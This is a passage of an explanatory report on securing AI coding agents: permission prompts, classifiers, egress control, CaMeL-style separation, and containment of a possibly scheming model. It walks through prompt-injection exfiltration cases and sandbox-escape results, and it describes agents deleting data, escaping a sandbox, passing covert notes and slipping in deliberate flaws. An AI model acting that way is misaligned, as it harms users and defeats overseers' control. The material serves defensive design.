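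Part of the problem is that the prompts show a command whose effects may depend on a file the user hasn't read. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever that script contains. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 incidents and weaknesses they studied.

Anthropic compared people with auto mode's classifier in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's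 rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Anthropic also reports that in 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and that in 6 cases the tester refused a dangerous command that the classifier allowed. Auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands in all, so adding a tired reviewer behind the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw one prompt a day might do much better, but the experiment didn't test that.

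The size of the gap is open to doubt. Anthropic ran the study and sells the product that did better. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer whose own database was at risk would presumably read more carefully. The dangerous commands were also obvious, and a classifier may do better on those than on borderline cases. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the 89% is less certain than 1,053 trials would suggest.

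Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

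These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in either mode. If the pipeline had flagged 2% of manual sessions and 10% of auto mode sessions, the harms it found would amount to 0.13% of all manual sessions and 0.24% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look worse. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

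Software developer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that approving every few steps doesn't make people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems and worries more about injection, for which he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's strong results. For accidents, the tester study is good evidence that routine approval prompts are a weak safeguard. A designer can let a classifier handle routine approvals and ask people only about the few actions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

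### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found a far higher miss rate. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clean up stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a job with almost the same name was off limits. A fixed rule determined which targets each request authorised. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

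This rate is much higher than Anthropic's 17% partly because Ji and colleagues counted actions that never reach the classifier. Agents made 93 of the changes with file-editing tools, which belong to tier 2 and so skip the classifier, and all 51 unsafe edits went through. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review, or 70.3%, so file edits explain only about 11 points of the difference.

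Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic collected accidents from ordinary work, and only those that a person had refused or flagged. The researchers say the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 17% is the better estimate for everyday mistakes that people notice, and the 81% applies when a vague request could mean several similar things. Neither figure is the chance that a session ends in damage, because both leave out how often the agent attempts something unsafe.

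The stress test was limited to one agent model and simulated services, and it ran each request only once. Of the 51 unsafe edits, 49 changed a local file that stood in for cloud storage. In a real cloud account, editing such a file wouldn't delete the stored objects. Unsafe edits matter more where project files control live systems, as deployment settings often do.

The misses still suggest that the classifier lacks information it needs. Auto mode let through 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a broad group. Both figures include unreviewed file edits, and the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. Deleting one branch looks routine unless the classifier knows who owns it, and ownership usually appears in the tool outputs that Anthropic withholds from it. The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed, so making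 it stricter would not have solved the problem. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without permission checks, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Checking effects instead of commands

A classifier that reads commands can also miss damage that isn't visible in the command itself. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a database migration with `make migrate`. The command runs whatever steps the project's files define under that name, and here they also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the agent was running exactly what the user had requested.

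An alternative, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of a container with no network access, executes the command there and summarises the effects for an approval model. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. In the migration example, the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the model rejected the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, and the tables survived.

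Wu and colleagues compared the two methods inside Claude Code on 102 tasks with destructive behaviour hidden in a project's tools. Damage occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode's classifier and in 6.9% with Caper. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 10.0%. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the approver, so these aren't error rates for the product Anthropic sells. Some of the tasks involved planted instructions rather than carelessness. But both methods used the same approver model, which supports their conclusion that information about effects accounted for the difference.

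Caper can undo only what happens inside its container. If the database is on another company's server, a trial run can reach it only with the network on, and then the damage is done before anyone has judged the run. The designer then needs a test copy of the remote system, which is another reason to separate staging from production.

### The deployment repair under these controls

The developer with the failing deployment can put most of this in place before she starts. She lets the agent write to the code repository and the package cache, but blocks it from her cloud credential file, which Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read by default. She gives the agent a staging-only key instead, which expires the same day and lets it deploy and read logs but not delete storage. She commits her work and backs up the files that Git ignores. A company service handles releases to production and waits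 for her approval before each one.

Several of the accidents from Anthropic's log would now do little harm. An agent that searches for other access tokens doesn't get the one in the credential file. One that skips a deployment check can break staging, which the team can rebuild. If it damages the wrong table there, the developer can restore a backup that the agent's key couldn't touch.

A faulty fix can still reach production, because it can pass every test in staging and she may approve its release at the end of a long day without reading all of it. The production database therefore needs backups and delayed deletion, even though the agent has no key to it. The agent can also edit the deployment settings in the repository without the classifier checking the change. If the company's service applied new settings automatically, such an edit could reach production without her approval, so the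 service has to hold those changes for review too.

Confidential information is harder to protect, because the agent needs to read the code and logs to find the fault. If it posts a log containing customer names to a public site to get help with an error, nobody can take the names back. The classifier has a rule against this, but it sometimes misses a violation. Removing customer data from the staging logs reduces the harm a leak can do. If the fault occurs only in production, the staging key won't be enough. The developer then has to collect the production logs herself or give the agent a read-only key, which can't delete anything but may expose every customer record it gives access to.

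## What more does it need if hostile text can take over the agent?

If hostile text can take over the agent, the sandbox also has to stop secrets from leaving. In a typical theft, planted text reaches the agent, the agent reads private data, and the data goes to a destination the attacker controls. The designer has to break that path somewhere. The main additions are egress control, which limits where the sandbox can send data, a ban on writing to files that trusted programs later load, and a way to keep credentials out of the sandbox.

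The workspace limits, narrow keys and backups that contain careless errors still help, but an attacker is now trying to defeat them. The attacker can look for a rare dangerous action that a careless agent would take only by chance, and ask for it. Telling the agent to find another route after a refusal suits a well-meaning agent, but it also gives an attacker more attempts.

Designers need to consider what the agent could do after an attack succeeds, because telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages isn't enough. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practices that don't create a hard security boundary. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies to assume that whatever an agent retrieves is untrusted.

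### Two rules for breaking the path

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Any tool that makes a web request allows external communication, even if it only loads an image. His rule is never to combine all three capabilities.

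The agent that repairs the failing deployment has all three. Its developer has already blocked the cloud credential file and issued a key that works only in staging, but the agent can read the company's source code and logs, open web pages and contact any server. If the page asking for a "diagnostics bundle" hijacks the agent, the agent can upload the code, the logs and the staging key.

She could remove some of the untrusted content by turning off web access, but packages come with documentation that strangers wrote, and the logs may contain text that visitors typed into the company's website. She can't remove the private data, because it is the code the agent has to fix. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers external communication generally the easiest of the three to remove. But the repair agent needs some of it to install packages and deploy to staging, so she can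 only restrict it.

OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a similar restriction, called Lockdown Mode. It limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, although planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the mode isn't meant for everyone because it reduces functionality.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a broader design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

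- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision from a person or another reliable check. The words "changes state" make the Rule of Two broader than Willison's trifecta. The rule also covers a hijacked agent that can't steal a production database, because it has no outside connection, but may still be able to delete it.

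One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can reach and change production systems. It keeps B and C and gives up A, by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. The repair agent could work this way if the fault were in the company's own code, but it would struggle if the fault were in an outdated package and the explanation were on a stranger's website.

The rule also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. The repair agent could research the error message online without access to the code or a key, then lose its outside connection before it opens the repository. Hostile text from the first stage would still be in its prompt, so the agent might already be hijacked when it saw the code. But it could no longer send the code anywhere. It couldn't deploy either, so the developer would have to review the fix and deploy it herself. Starting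 a new session with a short note she has checked would be safer, because the web pages would no longer be in the prompt.

Meeting the rule doesn't make an agent harmless. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without thinking. Unthinking confirmation is a serious problem, given how few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. An agent with only A and C can also read hostile text and then write code with a flaw that does damage later, when the company runs that code with access to customer data.

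### The controls and what each one blocks

NVIDIA's security testers treat prompt injection as the main threat to coding agents. Their *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists the controls they consider necessary. The first three controls in the table are mandatory and the rest are recommended.

| Control | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Network access only to known-good destinations | Uploads of stolen data, and remote control of the machine |
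| No writes outside the workspace | Changes to start-up files and installed programs that would later run outside the sandbox |
| No writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Commands that the development tool would run for the attacker |
| No reads outside the workspace | Searches for secrets and for weaknesses in the host |
| A sandbox around the whole development environment | Extensions and start-up scripts that run beside the agent with wider access |
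| A virtual machine with its own kernel | Attacks on the host's kernel |
| A new approval for every exception | Reuse of an approval that the user gave for something harmless |
| Secrets supplied from outside the sandbox | Theft of keys and tokens |
| Regular clean-up of the sandbox | A build-up of code and secrets for a later attacker to find |

Egress control means the sandbox refuses a connection unless its destination is on an allowlist or the user approves it. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, can enforce the list. Looking up a domain name also sends information out, so NVIDIA advises limiting lookups to designated servers. It also recommends company-wide blocks that individual users can't override, which would help if the repair developer is tired and approves every request.

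The ban on configuration changes covers files inside the workspace, where the agent can otherwise write freely. Coding tools load project settings that can define hooks, commands that run automatically on certain events, often outside the sandbox. A hijacked agent that can't send data anywhere could write a hook and wait for the tool to run it. If the change reached a shared repository, it could affect everyone who copied the project. NVIDIA therefore requires users to edit these files by hand rather than approve changes from a prompt.

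Hostile project settings can also do harm before the agent starts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the most direct case, a developer opened a stranger's repository to review it, and Claude Code ran a hook from the repository's settings file. Anthropic fixed the flaws by loading project settings only after the user consents. Instruction and memory files that the agent loads at startup need similar care.

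Keeping secrets outside the sandbox is only a recommendation in the list, but it should probably be mandatory for an agent that uses valuable keys. Egress controls can have holes, and a key that never enters the sandbox can't leave through them. The agent can send its request without a key, and a proxy outside the sandbox can add it. An attacker who hijacks the agent then has no copy of the key to use after the session, but the agent could still misuse the key through the proxy during the session, so the key's permissions matter as much as before.

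Exceptions to the sandbox are another weak point. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user can cause a command to run outside Claude Code's sandbox. The first version of Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the loop that runs the agent out of the virtual machine, because the whole product was unusable when the machine failed to start. Code that the agent executes still runs inside it.

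### When data leaves by a permitted route

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences are meant to catch actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had pasted in the request. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The 25 runs repeated one prompt, so they show how reliably that prompt worked, not how often phishing succeeds in general. They also show that a check based on the user's wishes fails when an attacker has deceived the user. Either hiding the credential file or blocking the upload would have stopped the theft.

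After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, and someone noticed that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the discussion so they could tell if an agent picked up the prompt.

A second attack got past an egress control that was working as designed. Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API, which programs use to access Claude, because the product can't run without it. An outside researcher placed a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

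Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as a grant of capability. Allowing a domain doesn't limit what the agent can do there or whose account it can use. If the service lets anyone open an account and store data, an attacker can use it to receive data from the agent. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to the API only if they carry that session's own token. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

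Willison has collected similar cases. The default allowlist in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it. Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data. An allowlist therefore needs review after it is written, because a site's ownership and functions can change.

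An agent can leak data even through its choice of permitted links. Claude's web tool could open links found on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul showed that the operator of a hostile site could learn a user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of links Claude opened. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. The leak is a simple example of Lampson's covert channels.

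The repair agent's allowlist might have only three entries, and each needs narrowing:

- The package registry should allow downloads but not publishing, because a published package could contain the company's code.
- The code-hosting site should accept changes only to the company's repository, because an attacker can open an account there too.
- The cloud provider may use the same domain for all its customers, so the proxy has to check that each request concerns the company's own staging account.

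Even then, an agent that can deploy to staging can deploy a program that sends data from the staging server, so the company has to limit that server's outbound connections too. OpenAI warns companies more generally that connecting an agent to a tool doesn't give it permission to use everything the tool can do.

### How well models resist

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of resistance to these attacks, a competition with 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and attackers could insert text in one place, such as a message or a comment. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply met conditions such as hiding what it had done. A few scenarios checked only one of the two.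 In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding tasks had the lowest rate of the three task types, at 2.5%. But an attacker can keep trying, and participants eventually broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate as attempts continued.

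The attackers saw the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages they would often lack in practice. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them weaker. But the attackers had only one turn, and real ones may be able to adapt their text as the agent responds.

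*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates of 25% to 60% for seven models acting as assistants for food delivery, in-store purchases and travel booking. The rates are higher partly because most of these models are older or smaller, and partly because some of the tests let the attacker change the agent's memory or standing instructions. A designer should check what the attacker could access before comparing such rates.

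Newer models did far better in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen beforehand, ten times each against the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in July 2026. An attack counted as successful if it caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or credential theft.

| Agent and permission setting | Successful attacks |
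|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed (average) | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Full Access | 19.03% |

The result for auto mode is 0 of 720 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But they were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario aren't independent. If every run of a scenario gave the same result, there would in effect be only 72 tests, and the limit would rise to about 4%.

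The test also shows little about auto mode, because Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack without it. Codex's Auto-review prevented more attacks, cutting the success rate by about two-thirds, but the model it protected was weaker to begin with. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The testers used their own browser connection, so the test didn't cover either company's browser safeguards.

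Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment. The 7% figure includes attacks Anthropic never saw. A determined attacker could still exploit that miss rate.

Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he could get Claude Code to run hostile code in auto mode in most of his attempts (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits* cautions that the sample was small and that Collab365 had not independently confirmed the rate. Still, one working attack is enough to show that a score of zero on a fixed test doesn't mean immunity. The Trajectory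 Labs attacks were tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody rewrote them after seeing how the newer models responded, as a real attacker could.

A fixed test also covers only the kinds of attack its designers thought of. Willison later agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. A test with more planted instructions might have missed it too. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode is a best-effort classifier and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and egress control.

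### Separating instructions from data

Some researchers try to remove the weakness by redesigning the agent so that hostile text never reaches the model that chooses its actions. The best-known design is CaMeL, which builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two language models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing that strangers wrote. It writes a short program that sets out the steps.
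2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a quarantined model with no tools does the reading and returns a result.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks it against security policies before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step that sends the notes to someone else. If the program has to take an address from the notes, the text could still change the recipient. The policies exist for that case and can block private data from being sent to anyone who doesn't have permission to see it.

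*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, while completing a comparable share of tasks. But the protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, a coordinator summarised the result, and a third agent sent the summary. Each agent used CaMeL. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request, including the attacker's text, as coming from its user, and emailed private data to the attacker.

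Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% may understate the benefit against an attacker who knows about the gap between agents and targets it, because most attacks in a general test probably don't. The separation somewhat reduces task success, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss generally shrank as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones.

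CaMeL may limit a repair agent more, because nobody can plan the repair before reading the logs. Untrusted data can select among the steps already in CaMeL's program, but it can't add new ones. If the logs reveal a fault that the privileged model didn't foresee, the agent has to stop or go back to the user.

*INFUSE* (2026) tested simpler versions of such controls on agents that use a shell. Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges, cut task success by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured, so an agent that had completed 80 of 100 tasks would complete only 20 to 29. A simplified control in the style of CaMeL reduced task success less but left the attack success rate roughly unchanged. Only extra training of the model produced a measurable gain in security. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, which did not include CaMeL's full interpreter. The results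 are therefore a reason for caution about partial copies of CaMeL, but they are weak evidence about the complete design.

Other designs attach labels to information. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data away from unauthorised destinations, from integrity labels, which keep untrusted information from influencing actions that need trusted input. The FIDES system maintains both labels for everything its planning model has read. If the repair agent opened a stranger's web page, its integrity label would drop and a policy could stop it from deploying. Reading the source code would raise its confidentiality label, and a policy could then stop it from posting online. The labels thus apply something like the Rule of Two automatically as the session goes on.

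But labels tend to spread. One web page can cause the rest of a session to be labelled untrusted, including harmless work unrelated to the page. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread among groups of agents, without using language models. In one experiment, five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, four of which introduced sensitive data. Routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls that carried a sensitive label by about 5 percentage points, compared with letting agents communicate directly when they needed to.

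A labelled call may still be allowed, so these figures measure lost usefulness only indirectly. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a better arrangement of agents slows the spread of labels but can't prevent it, and that systems also need a safe way to remove them. For the repair agent, the developer might check a short summary of a web page and mark it as trusted. That would bring back human review, but she would read only one paragraph instead of hundreds of commands.

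### Do better models make these controls unnecessary?

Some people at Anthropic have come close to saying yes. After the Trajectory Labs results, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a package's ordinary-looking test instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package.

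The optimists have a reasonable case, but a designer can't assume that the next model will be safer. Attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks bypassed, and in the public competition Anthropic's more capable models resisted better than its smaller ones. Across all 13 models, however, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance, and with so few models it could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Resistance seems to depend more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are.

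Even a low success rate can compromise several sessions when an attack reaches many of them. If 10,000 agent sessions read the same planted text and each had a 0.09% chance of obeying it, the attacker could expect about nine successes. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. This is why Willison dismisses products that claim to stop 95% of attacks.

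His standard is too strict for some uses. A hobbyist whose agent can reach only a public project and a test key loses little if an attack succeeds, and might reasonably rely on the model alone to resist attacks. A company whose agent can reach customer records has much more to lose, and attackers have more reason to keep trying. Companies also tend to give better models more access, so a successful attack can do more damage even as attacks become less likely to succeed.

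Better resistance to planted text also wouldn't have prevented the phishing theft. A model that reliably follows its user will follow a user whom an attacker has deceived, unless it learns to refuse some of the user's sincere requests. Egress control and hiding the credential file from the agent work whether the attacker deceives the user or the model.

Better models are most valuable for judging the work itself, which a sandbox can't do. OpenAI describes a coding agent that has to fix a bug in a private repository and encounters planted instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. Company policies can block both changes, and permissions can let the agent propose a fix without merging it. But the agent can still propose harmful code, and limits on files or networks can't detect a subtle flaw in a change it was allowed to make. If the agent reads a hostile page,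 the added controls can keep the company's keys and code from leaving, but the developer still has to find any flaw the attacker told the agent to put in the fix. A model that resists more attacks will leave her fewer flaws to find.

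## What more does it need if the model itself is the adversary?

If the model may be the adversary, the sandbox has to contain the agent even when everything inside it is hostile, and people have to check the agent's work as carefully as a stranger's. The controls against hijacking still help, because a scheming model can't steal a key without access to it and somewhere to send it. But the model can cause harm without any outside attacker.

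Controls that keep hostile text away from the agent therefore do little against a scheming model. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a coding agent may hold private data and change production systems as long as it reads only trusted text. A scheming model with that access already has everything it needs to cause harm. CaMeL has a similar gap because it trusts the model that writes the plan. A scheming planner could write the harmful step itself, and only CaMeL's security policies could block it. Starting a new session doesn't help either, since the model's goal comes from its training.

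The model may also have information about how its sandbox works. Anthropic has published the code for Claude Code's sandbox so that outsiders can inspect it, and later models may well be trained on that code. Anthropic has also seen a Claude model identify the benchmark it was being tested on and decrypt the answer key. A designer therefore can't rely on the agent failing to detect the sandbox.

Copies of the model may act alike without communicating, because they share the same training. Suppose a company runs 50 repair agents, each with a key to a different service. A careless error will usually damage one service, but 50 scheming copies could damage all of them on the same day. The designer therefore has to plan for the combined blast radius of all the copies. Shared training also makes one copy a poor reviewer of another's work.

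Finally, a scheming model may behave well until the stakes are high. Companies often give employees more access after months of reliable work, but a patient scheming model would work reliably to get that access, so a good record alone can't justify giving a model more.

AI control researchers design safeguards on the assumption that the model is untrusted. Google DeepMind now treats its own agents as potential rogue insiders, according to *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026).

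### A boundary that holds from the outside

A limit enforced by a program inside the sandbox fails once the agent takes over that program, so the important limits have to work from outside. Anthropic took this approach with the virtual machine it built for Claude Cowork, partly in case Claude someday behaves in a misaligned way. Two of the machine's six isolation mechanisms operate outside its kernel, so they would still work if Claude gained full administrative control inside. Anthropic keeps the other four minimal. The user's credentials stay outside the machine, and each session gets its own narrower token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's access.

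Like *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), the design treats everything inside the sandbox as compromised, whatever the reason an agent turns hostile. A misaligned Claude could still damage any file the user has shared with it in the workspace, so backups matter as much here as they do for a careless agent.

How strong the boundary must be depends on how well models can break out. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability with SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 escape tasks. In the original results, from March 2026, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, though a later part of the paper gives 56% for Opus 4.5. No model succeeded at the two hardest levels. Within about two months, Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded at least once on every task.

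Some of that gain may come from letting the newer models process up to 40 times as much text per attempt. But a real adversary could also spend more, and many of the original attempts cost only about a dollar. Ability varies widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, succeeded in 18% of attempts, and GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5.

These rates aren't estimates of how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained sandbox, because the researchers asked the models to escape, deliberately included weaknesses and kept monitoring to a minimum. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful breakout in the original tests used a publicly known weakness. Careful configuration and timely updates would have prevented many of these breakouts, although a more capable model might find a weakness that isn't publicly known.

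Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends at minimum a virtual machine with a restricted container inside it. For the repair agent, the work would move from an operating-system sandbox on the developer's laptop to a virtual machine that contains only the repository. If the agent escaped the inner container, it would then be in a machine with nothing else worth stealing.

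### Programs, memory and messages

Even a perfect sandbox boundary fails if a program outside it executes any instructions it finds in the agent's files. The ban on writing hooks and configuration files covers the most obvious cases. If the model is the adversary, the designer has to consider every program that handles its output, including those that build the code and display the logs.

For example, the repair agent has no production key, but the company's build server may hold one. The server runs code that the agent has written, and that code could use the key. The server should therefore build the agent's changes in a separate sandbox without production keys, and another service should release the result only after someone has approved it.

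OpenAI tightened its research systems along these lines after its agents escaped a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI designed the network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that remains when no current task needs it.

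The files an agent saves for later sessions need similar treatment. A scheming model could use them to tell later sessions what it has learned about the defences. The repair agent could start each job with no memory except notes the developer has read and chosen to keep. This would stop one session from passing its discoveries to the next through saved notes, though it wouldn't prevent all coordination.

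Messages between agents can carry the same information. Anthropic notes that a main agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than raw web content because the report comes from within its own system. If the model may be scheming, the receiving agent should trust the report no more than it trusts web content. Where the task allows, designers can apply Lampson's fallback for covert channels by limiting messages to a fixed set, such as "tests passed" or "tests failed". A model can still misreport the results, but it can't attach instructions.

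Strong isolation makes an agent harder to monitor. Security teams evaluating Claude Cowork found that their monitoring software couldn't see inside its virtual machine, for the same reason that Claude couldn't get out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. To guard against a scheming model, the logs should leave the sandbox as the agent works and go somewhere it can't edit them.

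Live monitoring also has limits. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That could stop a rogue agent from operating for days, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which disappeared in nine seconds.

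### Flawed work that the sandbox lets out

Suppose the deployment fails because the new version crashes when the service that checks customers' permissions responds slowly. The repair agent changes the code to try the check twice and let the request through if there is still no answer. The crashes stop. Every test passes, because the permission service in staging always answers quickly. But on a busy day in production, when the service slows down, some customers can open other customers' records.

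The sandbox worked correctly throughout. The agent wrote only to the repository, contacted only the approved servers and never saw a secret. Its job was to deliver a change, so the flawed change went out by the permitted route. A stronger virtual machine or a shorter allowlist would have made no difference, because a sandbox limits what an agent can reach but doesn't check the work it delivers.

A careless agent or a tired programmer could write the same line, but a scheming model would choose flaws that it expected the reviewer to miss. A review process that catches 90% of accidental flaws might therefore catch far fewer deliberate ones. The developer also can't infer the motive from the code, since the agent could say it made the choice to keep the service available.

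Research results and advice carry the same risk. Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, told Kahn that a model could sabotage work by presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws, leading people to the wrong conclusions. DeepMind's plan counts this among the hardest harms to detect. The repair agent could, for example, convince the developer that the permission service is faulty, and she might switch it off herself.

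Models are already good at sabotaging work when tests call for it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a summary of its model evaluations, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored near-perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and development, outperforming the human baselines. This doesn't show that the model would sabotage a real project.

Someone who knows the permission code should review any change to it, using tests that the agent didn't write. The finished program, like the agent, should also run with as little access as possible (least privilege), which can reduce the harm from a flaw that nobody catches. For example, if the database blocks customers from reading each other's records, the bad line causes an error instead of a leak.

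### Why clean tests are weak evidence

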